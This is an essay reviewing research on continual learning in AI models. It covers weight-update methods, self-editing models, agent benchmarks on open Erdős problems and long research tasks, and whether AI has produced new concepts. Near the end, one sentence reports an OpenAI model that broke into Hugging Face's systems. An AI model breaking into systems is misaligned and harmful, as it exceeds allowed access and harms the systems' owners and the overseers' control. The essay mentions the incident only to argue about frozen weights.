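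These cutoffs are too late to test Byrnes's own example, linear algebra, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century. Computer programming is a better subject. Levine and colleagues gave their models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. They compared these models with models of the same design trained on the web. A model got credit for a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts worked.

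The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but slowly improved with size. Every correct answer they gave was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

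Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the model had 100 attempts and could have succeeded by luck. A model that made the right change in only 3% of its attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The result shows that a model can make some use of examples from a field that didn't exist when its training text was written. This is far less than learning the concepts of programming and building on them.

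The failures are weak evidence for Byrnes too. The models are small by current standards, and much of their training text comes from poor scans. In one comparison, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. The models also got a few examples instead of a textbook, and many historical models couldn't fit a textbook in their context window. GPT-1900's window holds 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

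Later knowledge can also leak in. The 13-billion-weight model contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, which must have come from misdated or edited documents. Its chat version was also trained on conversations with a modern Claude model. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent leaks from Claude by restricting the answers in this training to words from historical sources.

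A fair version of Byrnes's experiment would need a much stronger historical model, a window large enough for a programming textbook, and questions that the book doesn't answer. Researchers could compare the frozen model with a copy trained on the same book to see how much updating the weights helps. They could also let the frozen model study for weeks and write notes, then give those notes to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy could solve harder problems with each new set of notes, that would be evidence against Byrnes's prediction. If its progress stopped after the first few chapters while the retrained copy kept improving, the case for relying on notes would be much weaker.

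## Learning by changing the weights after training

A student who understands matrices no longer has to reread the definition, because studying has changed her brain. Developers could try to give a language model the same benefit by continuing to train it after release. Gradient descent, the obvious method, can adjust the weights to fit any new text or feedback, but it tends to damage what the model could already do.

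### Why further training causes forgetting

A network spreads each ability over many weights that also contribute to other abilities. Training on new material adjusts whichever weights reduce errors on that material, even if older abilities depend on them. This can damage the older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and some evidence suggests that it gets worse in larger language models.

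A network with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so *b* has no effect on this output and training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

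Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would get both answers right. Training did not reach this solution because it used only the new example. It can reach it if developers mix old examples with the new ones, but they then have to keep the old data and repeat some of the old training every time.

They can also penalize large changes to the weights. Suppose that, with *b* fixed at 1, training minimizes

(*a* − 3)² + *λ*(*a* − 1)²

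The first term is the error on the new example, and the second grows as *a* moves away from its old value. If *λ* is 0, the network learns the new answer perfectly and gets the old one wrong by 2. If *λ* is 1, *a* settles at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1. If *λ* is very large, *a* barely moves, so the network keeps the old answer almost intact but hardly learns the new one. Much of the research on continual learning is a search for better compromises.

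Transformer calls the problem notoriously tricky, but Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He bases this view on the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

The main methods differ in what they change and in how much they leave to people:

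| Method | What changes | What guides the change | How long it lasts | Who chooses the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on weights (LoRA) | Small matrices beside the frozen weights | Example answers or scores | While the add-on is attached | Developers or customers |
| Add-ons written from a document | The same | A second network, trained in advance | While the add-on is attached | Whoever supplies the document |
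| Fast and slow memory | Special modules or layers | New or surprising input | Briefly in fast parts, longer in slow ones | Mostly researchers |
| Training during use | Some or all of the weights | The model's own predictions, without correct answers | For one input or for many | Nobody; the model uses whatever arrives |
| Online reinforcement learning | Often all the weights | Scores for the model's own answers | Until later training overwrites it | Developers set the tasks |
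| Self-editing | Weights that the model selects | Tests on practice problems | As long as people keep the edited version | Researchers |

### Small add-on weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of new ones beside them. Where the model used to multiply by a matrix *W*, it now multiplies by

*W*′ = *W* + *αBA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, they together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Detaching the add-on restores the original model exactly.

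Google already lets customers tune its Gemini models this way on its Vertex AI platform. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work well for amending recipes, but turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unmanageable number of them.

Making an add-on normally requires a training run. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained another network to write one from a document in less than a second. They started from a slower method called context distillation, in which a model answers questions with a document in its context window and a copy learns to give the same answers without seeing the document. The new network learned from a large collection of documents to produce roughly the add-on that context distillation would.

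In one test, the document contained a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. The network had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, but its add-ons let a small Gemma model recall the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window. On ordinary reading-comprehension questions, the model with an add-on achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window. On questions that required combining facts from long documents, it achieved about 85%. Context distillation with 25 practice questions reached 75% and took nearly eight minutes per document.

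These tests measure whether a model can recall and combine facts, not whether it can learn a new system of concepts. Context distillation is inherently limited in teaching new concepts, because it trains the model to give the same answers without a document that it gives while reading it. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook while reading it, as Byrnes predicts, distillation will mostly train those misunderstandings into the weights.

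Working in stages might get around this. A model that had absorbed the first chapter could read the second with its new weights. Doc-to-LoRA instead reads each part of a long document with the original weights and converts it separately, so what it learns from the first chapter can't help it understand the second.

A related method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), teaches skills instead of documents. The model attempts a task, and a copy of it that can see an expert's demonstration guides its training on that attempt. Because the model trains on its own writing, it stays closer to its old behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes roughly four times as long. SDFT also depends critically on how well the model learns from its context, the same limitation that context distillation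 has. The experiments used expert demonstrations, and learning from unstructured material such as user conversations is left for future work.

### Memory that changes at different speeds

The human brain seems to avoid catastrophic forgetting partly by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually. Google researchers have built several networks with a similar division.

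Titans, published in December 2024, pairs a small memory module with a larger core model. According to Transformer, the module updates its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the core stays frozen. Surprise is a sensible sign of new information, but false statements can be as surprising as true ones, so a memory that relied on surprise alone would store both.

Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network layers that learn at different speeds. Fast layers respond to new information immediately, while slow ones change little to preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard language models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google's benchmarks did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted his results were enough for full continual learning.

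Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni have since added a method they call sleep, which Google Research presented in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works:

1. While awake, the model takes in text and holds new information in its fast memory.
2. It then stops taking input and moves that information into unused weights in its slower memory, so new facts don't overwrite old ones.
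3. In a stage called dreaming, it generates training examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filters them and trains on the rest.

In one test, models learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages. With standard fine-tuning, the model got worse at earlier languages as it learned new ones, while the sleeping model lost almost none of its ability. The sleeping model also learned facts from documents better than fine-tuning did. These results address forgetting more directly than HOPE's did. Dreaming also adds some generation and selection, but it filters examples using gradients, which indicate how an example would change the weights, not whether it is true. People still design the network and set the training rules.

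Some methods train on whatever input arrives during use. A model that recognizes objects for a car might adjust itself as the weather changes from sunshine to fog, without anyone labelling the new images. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) uses a copy of the model as a teacher and trains the model to stay consistent with it. If the current version can't handle new conditions, the method brings back earlier versions that may suit them better. This works without human data selection, but consistency is a weak substitute for correct answers, because the model and its teacher could both mistake a lorry in the fog for a bridge.

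One version of this for language models, In-Place Test-Time Training (In-Place TTT), adjusts some weights as the model reads an input. In the form researchers tested for continual learning, the weights return to their original values before the next input, so the changes don't accumulate.

### Eight methods on the same model

Researchers usually test each method on tasks that suit it, which makes the results hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on the same tests, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

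Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, do not change the weights. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions by trial and error, and ACE edits a playbook of advice. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT train the model on supplied answers. GRPO and SDPO are forms of online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own recent answers. GRPO favours answers that score above their group's average and has been used to train theorem provers. SDPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other two methods are In-Place TTT and Cartridges. Cartridges freezes the model and trains a small add-on for each new body of material.

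The model went through several stages of learning, and the researchers tested it on every stage after each one. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is its score on stage *j* after it has trained up to stage *i*, and there are *K* stages, then backward transfer is the average of

*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)

over all the stages *k* before the last. Suppose a model scores 70% on the first of three tasks right after learning it and 50% at the end, while its score on the second falls from 60% to 55%. The changes are −20 and −5 points, so backward transfer is −12.5 points. The researchers also measured forward transfer, which is how much earlier training helps with a stage the model has not reached yet.

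**Unrelated tasks.** The model learned to use software tools and to answer questions about company finances and biology, with 500 training examples for each of the three tasks. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. In-Place TTT and Cartridges never improved steadily.

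**Changed facts.** The model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without losing facts that had stayed the same. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer matches the correct one. SDFT did badly this time, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did much better, gaining up to 0.062 on changed facts without a comparable loss on unchanged ones. GEPA scored highest on changed facts but forgot some unchanged ones. Its best score on changed facts was only 0.24, so no method learned them well.

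**Weak patterns over time.** The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. It trained on the reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from near 50% to about 62%, though fewer later years remained to test as training advanced. GRPO got worse on both past and later years. Share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, so training can reward lucky guesses.

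Some tasks have steps that build on each other. In Gmail, for example, the model might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A larger model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4% of three-step tasks without help and 46.5% with an ACE playbook. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from zero to 40.0%. Both models failed at nearly all ten-step tasks.

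Whether SDFT or GRPO did better depended on the kind of learning the model needed. In this comparison, SDFT used the model from the previous stage as its teacher, which keeps the new model close to the earlier one, much like the penalty in the two-weight network. This helps when the earlier knowledge is still useful but hinders learning when some of it is out of date. GRPO could replace outdated facts because it received reliable feedback on its answers, and it did worse when the feedback was noisy. An autonomous learner would need to be able to preserve useful knowledge, replace outdated knowledge, and tell which a situation requires.

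The results do not establish a general ranking of the methods, because the researchers ran most tests on one fairly small model with its extended reasoning turned off. They warn that larger models may behave differently.

### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights without gradient descent. They gave it the weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace. The model wrote code to change some of the weights, tested the edited version against the original and decided whether to submit the edit. It could run itself up to 20 times per session.

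Accuracy rose 6.6 percentage points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, on 490 unseen problems. The model answered each problem eight times, so it gave about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. This was the best of eight sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of the others, and the remaining two produced gains of 4.0 and 0.5 points. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance.

None of the eight sessions built on another, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but this is because the three edits happened to come in rising order of quality. Three independent results would come in that order one time in six.

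Most of the improvement seems to come from fixing a single fault. The original model often got stuck repeating itself until it reached the limit on answer length. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. In a separate session with a shorter limit, 80.5% of its answers were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The most successful edit raised one group of settings by 0.5 throughout the network. The model then finished more of its answers, but there is little sign that it learned any new mathematics.

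In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the model with random numbers until the copy solved almost nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and repaired the copy well enough to solve 33.0% of the test problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. It also needlessly changed 19 other matrices. Its change to the faulty matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so its tests failed to catch harmful changes. Smaller models did worse, and one with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero by editing itself.

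An earlier experiment shows a similar pattern. Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, edit a much smaller model. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. An automatically written article in The Rio Times reports that Astra could stop one small model from repeating itself endlessly but could not improve another that rarely repeated itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*) that Astra probably had this ability only because it had trained on similar experiments by people.

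### A proposal for a system that directs its own learning

In all these methods, people decide much of what the model learns and when. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes this as outsourcing learning to human experts. A toddler with a new toy might play with it at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions, and she can switch between these on her own. But AI developers usually set up each kind of learning as a separate stage.

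Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with three parts. System A learns from observation by predicting images, sound or text, as language models do in pretraining. It can learn a lot from large datasets, but it can't seek out the data it lacks, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns from action. It can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a clear measure of success.

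Each system would make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A might detect that a lamp tends to light up when someone is near a switch. System B could flip the switch to test whether it controls the lamp. System A could also predict the results of possible actions, so that System B would not have to try them all.

System M would control the other two. It would use signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors to switch the system between exploring, practising, replaying old memories and pausing learning. Its basic rules would stay fixed during the system's lifetime. Developers would find these rules, along with good starting points for Systems A and B, through an outer search analogous to evolution.

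This would let the system, rather than people, choose what to learn from next. The signal guiding that choice matters, because a system that sought out whatever it predicted worst could watch random static forever, since static never becomes predictable. One signal that Dupoux and colleagues suggest is learning gain, which would help because a system makes no progress on static and could move on.

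Dupoux and colleagues say less about how their system would judge ideas that have no quick practical test, such as a legal theory. System M could decide when to think harder about the theory, but the system would still need discernment to reach a good answer. They call their design a blueprint that needs substantial further work. Researchers have combined parts of Systems A and B successfully in games, but nobody has yet combined all the functions of System M in one design.

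### What people still supply

Nearly all these methods provide some form of accumulation, which Byrnes thought the models of early 2025 lacked. In most of them, though, people still carry out the rest of the learning loop. LoRA stores whatever its users have chosen to teach. Doc-to-LoRA works faster but would store a document whether or not it was accurate.

Online reinforcement learning comes closer to the full loop, as it does in theorem provers, but people choose the questions and decide how to score the answers. In the July comparison, even the scores for changed facts and share prices came from answers the researchers already had. Fan and colleagues' model generated its own edits and did much of the selecting, but people supplied the problems and correct answers, and the model could not build on its results from one session to the next.

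Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, made a similar criticism of Nested Learning, telling Transformer that it was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still feed these systems neatly packaged data. In his view, a system that learned as humans do would have to preserve its old memories, but also gather training data from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

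Developers could combine some existing methods. For example, theorem provers that learn by expert iteration could move each day's accepted proofs into a slower memory, which might better protect the provers against forgetting. But better storage would not help them choose important problems or judge work that no program can check.

Learning from the public would provide far more varied experience, but it would also let users influence the weights. Transformer warns that malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and that even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training. Liu adds that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

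A brief search of news reports up to December 2026 found no major laboratory that had released a general-purpose language model that keeps updating its own weights as people use it. Search Engine Journal discusses Google's sleep method only as a design that might ship. Customers can tune Gemini with LoRA, but they choose the examples and start the training. The nearest thing in wide use may be the algorithms that select posts on social media, which Transformer says "kind of" learn continuously. They adapt in real time to what users look at, but only within a single narrow task.

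## Whether the transition has begun

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that publicly available models did not have the full learning loop "to any significant degree". He thought their weak point was accumulation, because whatever a model selected was lost with the context window unless developers used it in training. He also thought training was partly tied to what people already knew.

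He limited the claim to public models. He linked to a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which he read as suggesting that OpenAI's unreleased models were starting to develop the whole loop.

### Gwern's suggestion

Gwern's comment, which Willison (2025) quoted on 16 January, is about why OpenAI would build a reasoning model such as o1. He thought much of the point was to produce training data for the next model:

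1. The model makes many long attempts at a problem until one reaches the right answer.
2. Developers cut out the dead ends, which leaves a short, clean solution.
3. The next model trains on such solutions and learns to find them with less searching.
4. It can then solve harder problems with the same effort, and those solutions become training data in turn.

AlphaZero's network improves in a similar way, by learning to predict the moves its own search would choose. Gwern stressed that longer searches bring quick gains that soon level off, so developers have to keep improving the model that does the searching.

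He was less confident than Byrnes's reference implies. He said he was trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, and that he didn't think the company was about to reach AGI. He wrote that the training might be a trick that raises scores only once, unless it also improved models in distant fields. A reader asked where the feedback would come from outside games, simple programs and formal proofs. Finding that feedback remains the main difficulty.

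In Gwern's process, a lineage of frozen models learns from its own solutions. OpenAI's published results don't show whether the process would continue without people to choose the problems and supply the answers.

Byrnes had not softened his view by 2026. In the discussion of his March essay on continual learning, he predicted that a closed system of language models could not invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights. A reader objected that a new system seemed to make mathematical progress much as people do. Byrnes replied that, unlike people, the system relied on Lean to judge its proofs, and he ended with "Time will tell!" Gwern's *‘continual learning’ directory* lists dozens of papers on the subject, some from 2026, but doesn't include his own verdict.

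### Five tests

Byrnes's claim is easier to check as five separate tests:

1. **No new human data.** The system improves without people giving it new text, problems or answers.
2. **Gains from running time.** It does better the longer it runs, by more than extra guesses would explain.
3. **Persistence.** It starts later tasks with what it learned from earlier ones.
4. **No checker.** It improves in fields where no program can judge the results.
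5. **No early plateau.** It keeps improving for as long as anyone has run it.

The fourth test is included because Byrnes means learning in any field. A system can fail the fifth test but can never pass it conclusively, because it might later stop improving.

| Test | AlphaZero | Model trained on proofs that Lean accepts | Agent with notes | Model that updates itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new human data | Yes, it needs only the rules | Partly, since people supply most of the theorems | Partly, since people set the task but the agent can run experiments | Not yet, since people supply practice problems and answers |
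| Gains from running time | Yes | Yes, as long as it finds new proofs | Often, within one task | In one early experiment that built on its own edits |
| Persistence | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in the weights | Only if someone keeps the notes and the model can use them | Yes, if people keep the edited weights |
| No checker | No | No | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| No early plateau | Yes so far, though perfect play is a ceiling | No, if it relies on expert iteration alone | Unclear, since most runs last hours or days | Unclear, since the experiments are short |

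AlphaZero, the oldest and narrowest of these systems, does best. Agents that take notes have nearly the opposite strengths, since they can attempt work in almost any field but retain little of what they learn. The transition Byrnes describes requires one system to have both strengths.

The table leaves out whatever companies have not published. It also has little on how well the agents perform long tasks, though researchers have now studied this in mathematics, engineering, AI research and programming.

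### Agents on unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on its own, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models Epoch AI tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

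Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, it solved 5 of the 68 at least once. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the details:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
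| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the main run. Some of the extra money went to re-solving the same problems, so this comparison exaggerates how quickly the returns fell.

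A pricing mistake allows a cleaner comparison of results at two budgets. Epoch AI did not know Astra's final prices during the main run, so the unsuccessful attempts continued to about $550, nearly double the budget. The extra spending raised the number of problems solved from two to three, though Epoch AI left the additional solution, to problem 1, out of the score.

More spending clearly helps, but it doesn't show that an agent is learning, because the repeated attempts appear to have started afresh. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, three independent attempts give it a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, even if it learns nothing from its failures. An agent would show evidence of accumulated learning if it found problem 571 easier because it had already solved problem 548.

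The agent had a memory and a to-do list, and it could delegate work to copies of itself. It also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither this more elaborate agent nor the library had improved accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. They kept both in case future models could make better use of them.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October solved many of them at once. That is a much larger jump than Astra achieved with extra attempts, but it came from a different model. OpenAI may have trained that model on proofs its predecessors found, as Gwern described, or improved it in some other way.

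### What agents gain from more time

RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare agents with human experts at different time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, but several newer studies have varied how long current agents may work.

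*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro did steadily better on machine-learning tasks as its time limit rose. Its score after a given number of hours also depended on the total time limit it had been given, which suggests that it explored more when the limit was longer.

In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training other models. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit increased from 45 minutes to 180. A good task must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained, and the only way to find out is to have that model try it. The longer limit gave Kimi K3 time to test its drafts this way and adjust them, and the gain came from having more evidence to judge them by.

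*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, provides the best evidence that an agent builds on its own work during a run. It compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total time, from which the agent submitted the one with the best test score. The long attempt scored 13 points higher on training a model and 7 to 8 points higher on designing buildings and aircraft. The two approaches tied on page layout and on filling gaps in data.

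If the agents had only been making independent guesses, splitting the time should have barely affected their results. Some of the difference may come from setting up the work again in each attempt, but part of it probably comes from agents building on their earlier work. However, the gains from extra time shrank as runs got longer, and on the aircraft task some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

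A fourth study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), seems to point the other way. It compared nine agents on open questions from 15 scientific papers and found that agents that ran for longer tended to do worse. The association was −0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that, leaving ties aside, the longer-running of two agents scored lower about 65% of the time. But the longest-running agents were also among the weakest, so this doesn't show that any agent would have done better by stopping early.

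These studies provide evidence that the second test is met within a single task. They provide much less evidence about persistence, because a useful discovery about one aircraft can help with the next only if the system retains it after the run ends.

### Open-ended AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, gave each one to an agent and asked an author of each paper to review the result. One question was about how language models adopt personas, and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments.

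The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small or badly designed tests, and never fundamentally changed course. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both spent less than half of their model budget. Even with an extra 24 hours, neither paper met the agents' own standard.

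Selection partly worked. The agents sent their drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a referee. It never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. The agents had the right criticism in their context windows, mixed in with many minor complaints, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered the experiments. The loop failed between selection and the next round of generation, because the agents didn't use the criticism to produce better ideas.

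Kirgis and colleagues point out that neither paper deserved to pass, so the study can't rule out that the referee rejects everything. The study also can't measure how often agents succeed, because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures, but newer models might do better. Even so, this is one of the few direct tests of a long run in a field without a checker, and it is evidence against the idea that the agents only needed more time.

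### When an agent has to live with its own code

A programmer who extends the same program for months has to work with earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. It has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total, in which an agent builds a program and then adds features stage by stage. In one problem, the agent writes a tool to search Python code, then extends it to support other languages and more complicated searches. The agent keeps its files between stages but not its conversation, so the program is most of what it accumulates.

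No agent completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict, because one early mistake can make an agent fail every later stage. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests for earlier features, GPT-5.5's score rose to 28.1%.

They also measured how far a program's complexity had collected in a few unwieldy functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function gets a weight:

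weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a function, and a function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200 and each small one weighs 5 × 5 = 25, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

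The agents' code became more eroded in 77% of the runs. It was twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source projects, which deteriorated less often as people revised them. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline.

Persistent files are therefore not enough for open-ended learning. The agents stored their work and built on it, but poor early choices made later stages harder, much as bad ideas do when a loose selector stores them. The experiment also deprived the agents of useful evidence, because they never saw the hidden tests, whereas real programmers get complaints from users. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than that of most other models, so later models may have improved further.

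### Whether AI has produced new concepts

In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Matrices are an example of such a framework. Once mathematicians had the idea, they could state and solve problems that were hard even to describe without it.

Several of AI's most impressive results came after he wrote this. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of this and two other well-known Erdős problems a watershed for AI in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to important research.

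Quanta Magazine reported in August that an AI proof had used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Mathematicians often make progress by connecting two fields, and a connection adds to knowledge when others can reuse it, as this one was. But both fields already existed, so this was a smaller step than inventing something like the matrix.

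Astra's disproof of problem 1 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a new idea. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there is such a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

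The question dated from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Astra's proof constructs a sequence of matrices and uses them to build the sets. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. One could say that Astra found the proof and a person found the better concept, or that the idea was already in Astra's matrices and Bloom only translated it.

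Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious for the same reason. They say that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell whether a solution is of this kind. They also distinguish solving problems from finding them, and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. To write a long proof, a model must find some of its own lemmas, but it doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking.

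People still make many of those decisions. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models could reproduce one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat once people knew to ask. This suggests that earlier models had unused ability and that choosing the question was part of the achievement.

AI now seems to have added at least some new ideas to mathematics. Its results do not yet clearly include a new framework on which a whole subject depends, but human mathematicians rarely produce one either, and the value of such a framework can take decades to become clear. Byrnes's question depends at least as much on what happens after a discovery. If people have to study a model's concept and carry it into later work, then people are accumulating the knowledge rather than the model.

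### Altman and the singularity

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reply with the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition. They summarise it as the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and start improving themselves, so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

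They argue that today's models do neither. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that month. The attack didn't change the model's weights, so the model learned nothing from it. This illustrates Byrnes's point about frozen models well, but they go too far in treating fixed weights as proof that AI cannot improve itself, since frozen models could still design better successors.

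Altman's statement and Byrnes's claim could both be true. A rapid succession of such models would justify some of Altman's excitement even if no system had begun open-ended autonomous learning. The transition could also begin with a system too slow and weak to look much like a singularity.

### What would refute "not yet"

In a comment below the review, Byrnes went beyond his claim about public models and wrote that the transition had not even started. A system that learned slowly but lastingly in several fields would refute this stronger claim, but perhaps not the weaker one. A theorem prover that improves only by using Lean refutes neither, since Byrnes had already allowed for narrow learning.

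In one possible experiment, an agent would spend months on half of Epoch AI's problems, saving notes or updating its weights, and then attempt the other half with $300 for each problem. A copy without that experience would attempt the second half on the same budget. Bloom chose the problems so that solving one should not immediately solve another, so if the experienced agent solved clearly more than the copy, it would probably have learned something general. At Astra's success rate of 3%, each agent would solve only about one problem out of 34, so the test needs easier problems or a stronger model.

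A similar experiment would work for research without a checker. Agents could carry out a long series of projects with no new human feedback between them, and experts could grade the first and last projects without knowing which was which. If the later work showed better judgment, and fresh copies of the same model did no better than before, this would be strong evidence that the agents had learned from their own experience. In programming, similar evidence would be an agent's code becoming easier to extend over many stages, particularly if the agent fixed its earlier mistakes without anyone pointing them out.

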